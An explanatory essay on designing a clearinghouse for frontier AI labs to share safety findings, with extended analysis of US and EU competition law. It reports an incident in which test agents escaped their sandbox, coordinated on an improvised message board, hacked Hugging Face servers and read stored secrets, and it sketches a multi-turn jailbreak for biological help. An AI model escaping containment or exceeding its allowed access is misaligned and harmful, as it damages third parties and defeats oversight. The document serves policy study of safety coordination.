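# Designing a neutral clearinghouse for sensitive AI safety data: anonymisation, fair access and transparency

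## What AI labs know about safety, and why an intermediary might carry it

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In testing and selling their models, the labs learn things that outsiders mostly cannot: which tricks get a model to drop its refusals, who is trying to misuse it, what dangerous work it can do, and how it behaves when it works unsupervised. Safety information means these findings and the defences against the problems they reveal. The labs build similar systems in similar ways, so a weakness at one may well exist at another, and a warning could spare the others from discovering it through an accident.

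A safety warning from an AI lab usually also reveals facts about the lab's products and plans. Competing firms have good reasons to guard such facts, and competition law limits how freely they may share them with each other. One way around this problem is a clearinghouse, an intermediary that collects information from several firms, removes what identifies the source or exposes it commercially, and releases the rest under set rules. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by six large AI developers, already does part of this job.

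### What the labs know

Flaws in safeguards are the most familiar kind of safety information. A safeguard is the training or filtering that makes a model refuse a dangerous request, and a jailbreak is a repeatable way round it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that some labs have defences others could use. But engineers who write up such a flaw normally name the model version, describe how the filters fit together and give the attack's success rate. A competitor could use these details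 to infer roughly how much the lab invests in screening and what its next update will change.

Labs also learn about attacks and the people behind them. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) for reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A lab knows this from its account records, so a report on an attacker can expose customers, usage volumes and detection methods. Sometimes the safety and commercial interests are hard to separate. In adversarial distillation, for example, an outsider trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Meserole objects that the copy acquires the capabilities without the safeguards. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming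 Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exchanging information on these attacks. All three also stand to lose business to the copies.

Labs often discover dangerous capabilities before a model is on sale. Meserole's example is Anthropic's Mythos, the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws by itself. A lab that warned its rivals of such a result before release would reveal that the model exists, how strong it is and roughly when to expect it. All of that is commercially sensitive information, meaning facts that would help a rival predict or match a firm's prices, costs, output, release plans or technical strategy.

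Labs can share evaluation methods more easily than test questions or results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a July 2026 brief on testing models for weapons and cyber risks in several languages, and a lab can use advice like that without seeing another lab's scores. Test questions lose their value if they leak into training data, and results rank one firm's product against another's.

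That leaves incidents, in which a model or its user does harm, and near misses, in which harm almost happens. Reports on these probably contain the most commercial detail, because explaining what happened tends to involve describing how the lab trains its models, what infrastructure it runs and what it was about to release.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers, chiefly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded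 four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first warning sign to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its own network on July 19 and connected the two events a day later. Each company had held only part of the information about the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently had not known of any outside victim until Hugging Face went public.

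Much of what OpenAI learned afterwards would be useful to any lab that runs similar tests:

- None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents with no honest way to finish, and no easy way to give up, kept looking for other ways.
- OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. Its later analysis found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
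- The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software that surround its public product.

A rival could act on any of these points without knowing whose models had misbehaved. The problem also extended beyond OpenAI. Axios reported that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. A warning in late May would have given any lab running such tests a reason to check them.

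OpenAI disclosed commercial details in the same document. It said that an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, that the company had paused a form of training on its latest models, and that its largest planned run of that training remained on hold. All of this would be useful to a competitor choosing a launch date. OpenAI published it after the victim had already gone public. A lab would have much less reason to publish such details about a near miss that no outsider had noticed.

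### An invented case

In this fictional example, there are six frontier labs, A to F. Lab B's testers find that its safeguards fail when a user splits a request for dangerous biological help into harmless-looking pieces spread over a long conversation. B suspects that other labs have the same flaw, because several screen conversations in much the same way.

B's internal write-up contains the full transcripts, the filter's failure rate, the name of an unreleased model on which the attack works even better, and the date of the planned fix, which falls two weeks before that model's launch. B now has to decide how much, if anything, to tell A, C, D, E and F.

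### Why lab B might keep quiet

The most obvious worry is that rivals would get a fix that B paid to find. If B sent the write-up unedited, they would also get a launch date. A salesperson at lab C could also mention to a customer that B's filter leaks.

Liability also discourages sharing. A warning to five competitors is a written record that B knew of the flaw, and a court or prosecutor might ask for it. Axios reported that, in the week OpenAI published its technical report, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. Concern about reputation is another reason to stay silent. One academic, Torr, told Scientific American that some companies might not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI and Hugging Face were.

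B's lawyers may also be unsure how a court would judge the exchange under competition law. The test is, roughly, whether an exchange between rivals weakens competition more than it helps customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this doubt deters labs even where the fear has little basis. He cites a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. In June 2026, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on competition law and on export controls.

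Even without these worries, B would face a free-rider problem. Felstead, drawing on earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, treats safety among competing labs as a collective-action problem in which all would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by holding back. As a made-up example, suppose a lab loses 3 units in staff time, legal risk and competitive advantage when it sends a report. Each of the five recipients gains 2 units, and the sender gets 1 back, since a disaster at any lab would bring suspicion and regulation on all of them. The six labs together gain 5 × 2 + 1 − 3 = 8, but the sender loses 2. If each lab has one such report and the other five send theirs, a lab that also sends its own ends up with 10 + 1 − 3 = 8, while a lab that only receives ends up with 10.

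More generally, let *c* be the sender's cost, *b* the benefit to each of the five recipients and *r* what the sender gets back. Sharing a report makes the group better off whenever *c* < 5*b* + *r*, but it makes the sender better off only when *c* < *r*. Every report whose cost falls between *r* and 5*b* + *r* should therefore be shared but is not.

An intermediary can lower *c* by hiding the source and settling the legal terms in advance, or it can make access depend on contributing. Six firms that deal with one another for years may also keep each other contributing, since a lab that never shares data will eventually stop receiving it. Anonymity weakens this incentive because only the intermediary can see who is free-riding.

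### Three ways to pass on a warning

B could go to each lab directly. This allows the deepest cooperation, and Felstead prefers it for joint technical work. His main example is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, though only on models that were already public. Direct dealing scales badly as a way to spread warnings, because six labs form 15 pairs and each pair needs its own contacts, contract and legal review. The recipient also knows who sent the warning.

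Outside researchers' experience suggests that one-to-one reporting is patchy even for those with good connections. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes labs that listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and do not promise to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Labs might respond faster to a report from a rival than to one from a non-profit, or they might treat it with more suspicion.

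Publication reaches everyone at once, including labs that don't belong to any information-sharing group, and it lets outside experts check the work. But it also reaches attackers. The write-up of B's flaw is an information hazard, meaning true information that can do harm when it spreads, and publishing it before the other labs have fixed their filters would give attackers a working method. Publication is better suited to lessons than to unfixed flaws. OpenAI's long account of the Hugging Face incident, for example, was reasonable to publish because its lessons were mostly about running tests safely.

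With an intermediary, B deals with one counterpart under one set of terms agreed in advance. The intermediary's staff can remove the launch date and the model's name, check whether the flaw affects others, and send each lab what it needs. They can hide that B was the source, which neither of the other routes can do, although with only six labs the others may guess. An intermediary also has drawbacks. It holds several firms' secrets in one place, which makes it a target for attack. Competitors could use it to coordinate on business matters, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The extra step adds some delay.

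The same information can also travel by more than one route. Before its members had any formal agreement, the Frontier Model Forum arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's misuse reports.

### Sharing, reporting and response

A clearinghouse of this kind handles voluntary sharing. People often run that together with two other activities, the reporting of incidents to an authority and the response to an incident under way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them along these lines:

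| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ahead of harm | After a qualifying event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

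The Hugging Face incident involved all three. The response was a hurried effort in July. The Record reported that safeguards on AI models blocked the forensic work of Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to an openly available model they could run themselves; OpenAI later gave them access to its own models without the restrictive filters.

Whether a lab must report an incident depends on the jurisdiction. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California has since added one, but its officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. OpenAI did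 notify the EU authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act covered the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones.

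None of that passes the lessons on to other labs. Kara points out that the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn across the industry. A regulator can know about lab B's flaw while labs A and C remain exposed to it.

Kara and the Forum disagree about how far the duty to report should reach. Kara wants mandatory regimes to cover near misses and events during training and internal testing. It also wants trials of safe harbours, rules that protect a company from legal action if it reports early and candidly. The Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It warns that broad reporting duties produce too many trivial reports, and that companies will say less in a sharing group if taking part triggers a legal duty to report. The Forum's preference is unsurprising, since its members are the companies that would bear the duty, and Kara's case is strengthened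 by the fact that California's threshold missed an intrusion into another company's production servers. But the Forum's second warning applies however wide the duty is. B will send less to a clearinghouse if every submission may count as an admission of wrongdoing, so the designers have to decide the legal status of submissions before they ask for any.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation, in which the members' technical experts and lawyers settled the agreement's scope and legal protections. Meserole confirmed in June 2026 that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are party to the agreement.

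The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories of information that the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to access models without authorisation or manipulate them, along with the people and methods behind those attempts. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or autonomous action by the model. Lab B's flaw would fall under vulnerabilities. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents seems to fit capabilities of concern, but lessons about test design or slow escalation inside a company do not clearly fit any of the three.

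The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security:

- detecting threats and building intelligence on attackers;
- developing models more safely, for example by generating training data that closes a known gap;
- preparing plans for incident response;
- designing evaluations, including automated tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail);
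- strengthening safeguards against known attacks;
- safety research;
- writing internal policies and compliance procedures;
- monitoring for abnormal behaviour, intrusion or misuse;
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

A rule limiting how information may be used makes sense when the information is valuable for more than one purpose, but compliance is hard to check from outside. Training data that closes a safety gap also improves the product, and nobody can easily tell which aim an engineer had in mind.

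The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful ends in biology and cybersecurity. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is encouraging, and it shows that six competitors can get their lawyers to approve such a scheme. But the Forum is describing its own pilot and gives no figures or worked example, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share new, embarrassing flaws or mostly material that they would have published anyway.

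In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies, and in May it said it was working on the expansion. FAR.AI broke the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 in a test, but xAI is not one of the six members, so a jailbreak warning shared only among them would not reach it.

Felstead said in 2025 that there were "very few public details" about how the sharing works, and that remains broadly true. The Forum has not published the text of the agreement. In its public accounts, it does not give the number or timing of reports or the share that each member sends. It also does not explain whether recipients learn who sent a report, who inside a member company may read it, or what happens to a firm that breaks the rules on use.

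The Forum's published lists show no further update on the sharing scheme since June 2026 and no non-member joining it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile been planning a separate standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The main addition since June is a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed one on June 30 (Resilient Cyber, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*), and the Forum released its first version in November (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, November 10, 2026). The Forum's version scores jailbreaks in four categories: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier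 Cyber Threats*).

A shared scale should help with Gleave's complaint that labs dispute severity, and a score reveals much less than a transcript. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until December 21. The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so lab B, whose flaw concerns biology, could not yet use it.

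## When competition law forbids rivals to exchange information

Lawyers for six labs have approved one sharing agreement, but the labs still want regulators to tell them what they may share. Their doubt is understandable, because in both the United States and the European Union, competitors can break the law by exchanging information even if they make no agreement on prices. Whether an exchange is legal depends mainly on what the information is about, how many firms compete in the market and why the competitors are exchanging it.

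### How information softens competition

Suppose lab A sells to business customers at privately negotiated prices and makes a monthly profit of $6 on each of 100 customers. A $1 discount would attract 40 more customers and raise A's monthly profit from $600 to 140 × $5 = $700. Once lab B notices and matches the discount, the 40 customers go back to B, and A earns only 100 × $5 = $500 a month. If B takes *t* months to respond, A earns 700*t* + 500(12 − *t*) over a year. This exceeds the $7,200 A would have earned without the discount only if *t* is greater than 6.

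So the discount is worth offering if B needs eight months to find out about it, but not if B sees A's prices in a weekly report. A therefore keeps its price up and customers pay more, even though neither lab has promised the other anything.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes this effect as a softening of competition, and stresses that it can happen without collusion. The statement explains the department's settlement with Agri Stats, which collects data from US meat processors and sells it back to them in detailed reports. Information about output and costs can have the same effect as information about prices, because it helps firms predict what their rivals will charge. It can also help colluding firms catch anyone who breaks their agreement.

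According to the government's complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026), the chief executive of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors in 2009 that increasing production made no sense because he saw a lot of information from Agri Stats showing "that nobody's going to ramp up". Information about release plans could have the same effect in AI. If lab C learned that a flaw would delay lab B's next model until the spring, C could put off its own upgrade or price cut.

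According to the Justice Department, four features make an exchange riskier:

- Sensitivity: the information reveals strategic choices, especially about prices, output or costs.
- Granularity: it describes individual companies, customers or products. Averages and anonymised data are usually safer but can still cause harm.
- Recency: it reflects current conditions. Data several months old can still be current if, for example, the industry renews its contracts once a year.
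- Reliability: competitors trust it, perhaps because a third party has audited it.

A useful jailbreak warning from a safety clearinghouse almost inevitably has three of the four features on this list, because it is detailed, recent and checked by someone competent. The labs' best defence is therefore that the information isn't commercially sensitive.

The department also points out that firms have less reason to invest in innovation if competitors can quickly copy the results. This could apply to safeguards, since B might spend less on inventing filters if every rival got them within a week. The effect is probably small when a lab needs the safeguard for its own protection anyway, but it's a reason to treat a warning about a flaw differently from a full technical description of the defence.

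### The American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A lab that adjusts its prices after watching its rivals' public prices has made no agreement, so it doesn't violate Section 1. But a contract to pool private information is an agreement, so a plaintiff can challenge the exchange itself without proving a secret deal on prices.

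Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means that they condemn them without examining their effects or hearing excuses. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers belong in this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which usually has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. Higher prices are direct evidence of this. The plaintiff can also show that the firms have market power and that the agreement is likely to do harm.
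2. The defendants show that the agreement has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the benefit in a less harmful way.

Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, unless it serves a price-fixing deal. The Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that even exchanges of price data can sometimes make a market more efficient. That makes a criminal case over safety warnings very unlikely, but a civil case remains possible. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, as Felstead explains, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

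*Todd v. Exxon*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2001, is the most useful guide to how courts apply these steps to information exchange. An Exxon employee alleged that fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had shared detailed salary data, partly through a consultant, and used it to hold down pay. A lower court dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it and considered two groups of factors.

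An exchange of information is more likely to harm competition if a few firms control most of the market, if their products are interchangeable and if customers can't easily go without them. The risk also depends on whether the information is current or historical, whether it identifies particular firms and whether the public can see it too. In *Todd*, the companies allegedly shared current salaries and future salary budgets, discussed them at meetings and kept the information from the employees.

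The market factors mostly count against frontier labs. Six labs is a smaller group than the fourteen companies in *Todd*, and many business customers could switch between the labs' models. The labs can't do much about these factors, but they can control what they exchange. A description of a jailbreak would be current and secret, like the salary data in *Todd*, but it would not help a lab predict what its rivals will charge or pay.

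### Why safety is a limited excuse

A lab may not be able to answer an antitrust complaint just by pointing to the danger of biological weapons. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) shows why. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and careless work, and so to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition is itself a bad idea.

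Safety can still matter under the ruling. If lab B warns the others about a weakness and each improves its filters, customers get better products from firms that still compete on price, features and launch dates. Courts can count that as a benefit. Even if it's true, a claim that labs must release models more slowly because competition makes them careless is much closer to the engineers' argument.

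Coordinated pauses are the clearest example. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a common auditor tests every lab's models and tells the other labs when a model fails. The labs commit in advance to pause some of their work if that happens. Felstead thinks this could function as a joint restriction of output, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs argue that the rule of reason should apply. A lab that decides on its own to pause, without any express or implied agreement, runs little risk.

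A clearinghouse could enter the riskier arrangement unintentionally. Suppose it sends out B's warning and recommends that nobody launch a model until a fix is ready, and all six labs comply. A plaintiff could argue that the labs had agreed to delay their products. It would be safer for the clearinghouse to describe the flaw and its severity and let each lab decide alone what to do about its launch.

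### The guidance that American firms have lost

For many years, firms could avoid much of this uncertainty by staying inside a safety zone, a set of conditions under which the agencies said they would not normally bring a case. The best-known one for information exchange came from the agencies' 1996 policy statements on health care. It covered surveys of prices and pay among health-care providers that met these conditions:

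- A third party managed the survey.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25% of any statistic, on a weighted basis.
- The results were aggregated enough that readers could not work out any one provider's figures.

The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* reports that firms in other industries also relied on these conditions. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior antitrust official at the department, argued in a speech that modern software can extract competitively useful information from old data and that an intermediary can sometimes make an exchange more harmful.

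The zone would have only partly helped AI labs. It suited statistics, such as the average number of serious jailbreaks per lab, though with six labs, one could easily exceed the 25% limit. An individual warning would not have fit, because it comes from one firm and loses most of its value if it arrives three months late.

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included a safety zone for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, wants the agencies to restore the safety zone and add a 25% threshold for joint research. Neither would do much for the Frontier Model Forum's members, whose combined share of the market for the most capable models must be far higher. ICLE also asks for a safe harbour for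 sharing intelligence on cyber threats, and something similar would help the labs more.

The two agencies opened a joint inquiry on possible new guidance on February 23, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked which new technologies and business models need guidance, and gave information and data sharing as an example. It accepted comments until April 24.

Several free-market organisations used the inquiry to ask for clearer rules on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute devoted its comment to AI safety and security. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, argued that safety testing, common categories for incident reports and work on preventing misuse are ordinarily good for competition. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, would still exclude some conduct from any safe harbour, including agreements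 on price or output and exchanges of sensitive information that the project doesn't need. The American Action Forum suggested that sharing "non-economic data" is unlikely to raise concerns. That phrase would probably cover most jailbreak reports, but it is too vague for a lab's lawyers to rely on.

The agencies don't appear to have issued a replacement yet. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By the autumn, public attention had moved to AI companies' more ambitious request for an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity. In November, most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed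 a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

People who oppose an exemption for slowing down may still accept the exchange of warnings, which restricts nobody's output. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This seems right for technical warnings. But the lack of guidance causes problems even where the law is favourable. ICLE cites an April report by Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about adversarial distillation.

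### The European tests

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. It applies to any lab whose conduct affects the European market, wherever the lab is based. A concerted practice is contact between firms that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with cooperation. If competitors exchange sensitive information and stay in the market, the courts presume that they use it. The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

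A restriction can be illegal by object or by effect. A restriction by object is so likely to do harm that the authority doesn't have to prove actual effects. For a restriction by effect, the authority compares the market with what would have happened without the exchange. This resembles the American distinction between per se illegality and the rule of reason, but EU law puts some pure exchanges of information in the stricter "by object" category.

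The leading recent example is *Banco BPN* (2024). For more than ten years, Portuguese banks told each other every month how much they were lending and what margins they planned to charge. The competition authority did not accuse them of fixing prices, but the EU's Court of Justice held that such an exchange can still be a restriction by object. In a concentrated market, exchanging confidential information about competitors' future intentions on even one important term, such as the margin on a loan, can be enough.

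The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors have a chapter on information exchange. Its examples of restrictions by object include exchanges about pricing intentions, production capacity, commercial strategy and the future product characteristics that matter to consumers. Lab B's launch date, combined with what its next model can do, resembles these examples closely enough to be a concern. The guidelines set no fixed age at which information becomes harmless. That depends on how quickly the market changes, and a product generation in AI can last only a few months.

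Under the guidelines, a one-way disclosure can also be a problem. If B sent its unedited file to lab C, C would share the risk unless it said clearly that it did not want the information or reported the matter to an authority. So recipients also have reason to want an intermediary that removes such details first.

*Asnef-Equifax* (2006) is more encouraging for a clearinghouse. Spanish lenders shared a register of borrowers' debts and payment records, run by a separate company. The Court of Justice found that the register did not restrict competition by object, because its purpose was to help lenders judge credit risk. Nor would it normally restrict competition by effect, provided the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal which lender had supplied an entry, and all lenders could use it on non-discriminatory terms.

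A safety clearinghouse has a similar purpose, since it helps firms judge a risk they all face. It could meet the conditions on anonymity and access, but the market for frontier models is probably too concentrated for the labs to rely on this case alone.

If an exchange does restrict competition, the firms can still defend it under Article 101(3). They have to prove all four of its conditions, which would apply to B's warning roughly as follows:

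- *The exchange improves production or promotes technical progress.* Better filters should qualify, especially if the clearinghouse can show that recipients fixed real flaws.
- *Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.* Users of the models get a safer product. Most of the benefit of preventing a biological attack goes to the general public, but users are part of the public and share in it.
- *The restriction is indispensable to the benefit.* The other labs need to know how the attack works. They don't need B's launch date.
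- *The exchange does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.* The labs go on competing on price, quality and timing.

Indispensability is the condition that matters most in practice. It has much the same effect as the third step of the American rule of reason, because in both systems labs risk liability if they share commercial details that the safety work did not need.

### Why an intermediary is no shield

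Even if labs never talk to each other and deal only with the clearinghouse, they can form an illegal hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the intermediary as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. American courts also look for a rim, meaning an understanding among the competitors themselves. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although Apple was not a publisher.

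European competition law can apply to an intermediary that sells nothing in the market. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for a cartel of companies that made heat stabilisers, which are additives used in plastics. It also collected and supplied their sales data and offered to mediate when they disagreed. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand €348,000, and in 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the decision because the firm had actively and knowingly contributed to the cartel.

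A clearinghouse that passes on jailbreak reports is very different from that. The case would become relevant if the clearinghouse's staff noticed labs discussing prices or launches at its meetings and kept hosting the meetings. A separate clean team for sensitive material would reduce the risk, but someone also has to be willing to stop a meeting.

Software can also act as a hub. ICLE describes how rival firms can feed confidential data into a common platform that recommends prices to all of them. In the Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, the proposed settlement allowed recommendations that use a landlord's own data or public data, but not its competitors' private data.

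The Agri Stats case is the most relevant warning for a clearinghouse because it concerns an intermediary whose main business was exchanging information. The company took data directly from meat processors' accounting systems, audited it and converted it to common categories. It sent back weekly and monthly reports that compared each processor's prices with its rivals' and, in many cases, showed costs and output for individual plants. The reports were "loosely anonymized", according to the Federal Register text of the complaint. Some product categories had as few as two participants, so each could work out the other's figures by subtracting its own.

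The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices the reports showed were low as to cut prices the reports showed were high. He also measured what happened after Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports when private plaintiffs sued. Allowing for other influences, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. These figures come from one side's expert and were not tested at trial. Agri Stats argued there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The company also said that its reports did not disclose actual prices and resembled ordinary benchmarking studies.

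A safety clearinghouse might want a rule like the company's "give-to-get" rule, which required processors to submit complete data to receive reports. The government said this rule stopped firms from hiding information and so made coordination easier. The same rule would help with free-riding among AI labs, but a clearinghouse that adopts it should require only safety information.

The other was refusing to sell reports to meat buyers, farmers and workers. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called it a "significant red flag" when companies share data with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for everyone else. A clearinghouse has a better reason for secrecy, because publishing an unfixed jailbreak helps attackers. But that reason covers only the dangerous details and usually stops applying once the labs have fixed the flaw.

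### Where the Agri Stats litigation stands

In February 2026 Judge John Tunheim refused to end the government's case early because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The parties filed a settlement on May 7, shortly before the trial was due to begin. Its main terms are:

- Agri Stats must stop providing sales reports and private pricing information to competing processors.
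- It may generally report production, cost and labour data only as industry averages or averages by quartile.
- Data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if it reflects production decisions.
- Statistics that reflect at least half of the sales in a meat segment need data from at least three processors, none of which may supply more than 70% of it.
- Most reports must be on sale to anyone interested, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
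- A monitor will check compliance for up to seven years, and the judgment will last for ten.

Agri Stats has had to follow these terms since the court's order of May 18. The judgment becomes final only if Tunheim finds it in the public interest after a 60-day comment period, which began in June. He doesn't appear to have done so yet. In Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, the lawyer Lee Hepner said the deal still lets the company receive sensitive information and encourages processors to share more of it publicly instead.

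Private cases have also continued. On November 24 a federal judge in Illinois gave final approval to about $90 million in settlements that direct buyers of turkey reached with six producers and Agri Stats, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026). The approval is not a finding that anyone broke the law. In October, the judge had allowed some claims by other turkey buyers against Tyson and another company to go to trial and ruled for the remaining defendants, as Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* reported. Chicken consumers asked in August for final approval of a separate settlement with Agri Stats.

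WilmerHale noted that the government's case would have been the first federal enforcement trial in decades to focus on information exchange. Because the case settled, firms have a detailed example of what the department will accept but no modern ruling on the legal limit. The settlement's terms suit routine reports about prices and costs but are a poor template for safety warnings. A 45-day delay would defeat the purpose of a warning about an unfixed flaw.

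### Sorting lab B's file

Lab B's write-up includes the details of the attack, how much computing power B used to train and run an improved filter, and how much B expects to raise its prices to pay for it. The ratings below apply the tests above to each item. They are judgements, because no court has ruled on a jailbreak warning, and they assume that the other five labs would see the item and know or guess that it came from B.

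| Item | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack pattern | Low | It is technical and tells rivals nothing about B's prices, output or plans. They need it to test their own models. |
| Fix | Low | It improves the other labs' products. The risk rises if the labs agree to adopt it together, delay launches until it is ready or share far more of B's design than they need. |
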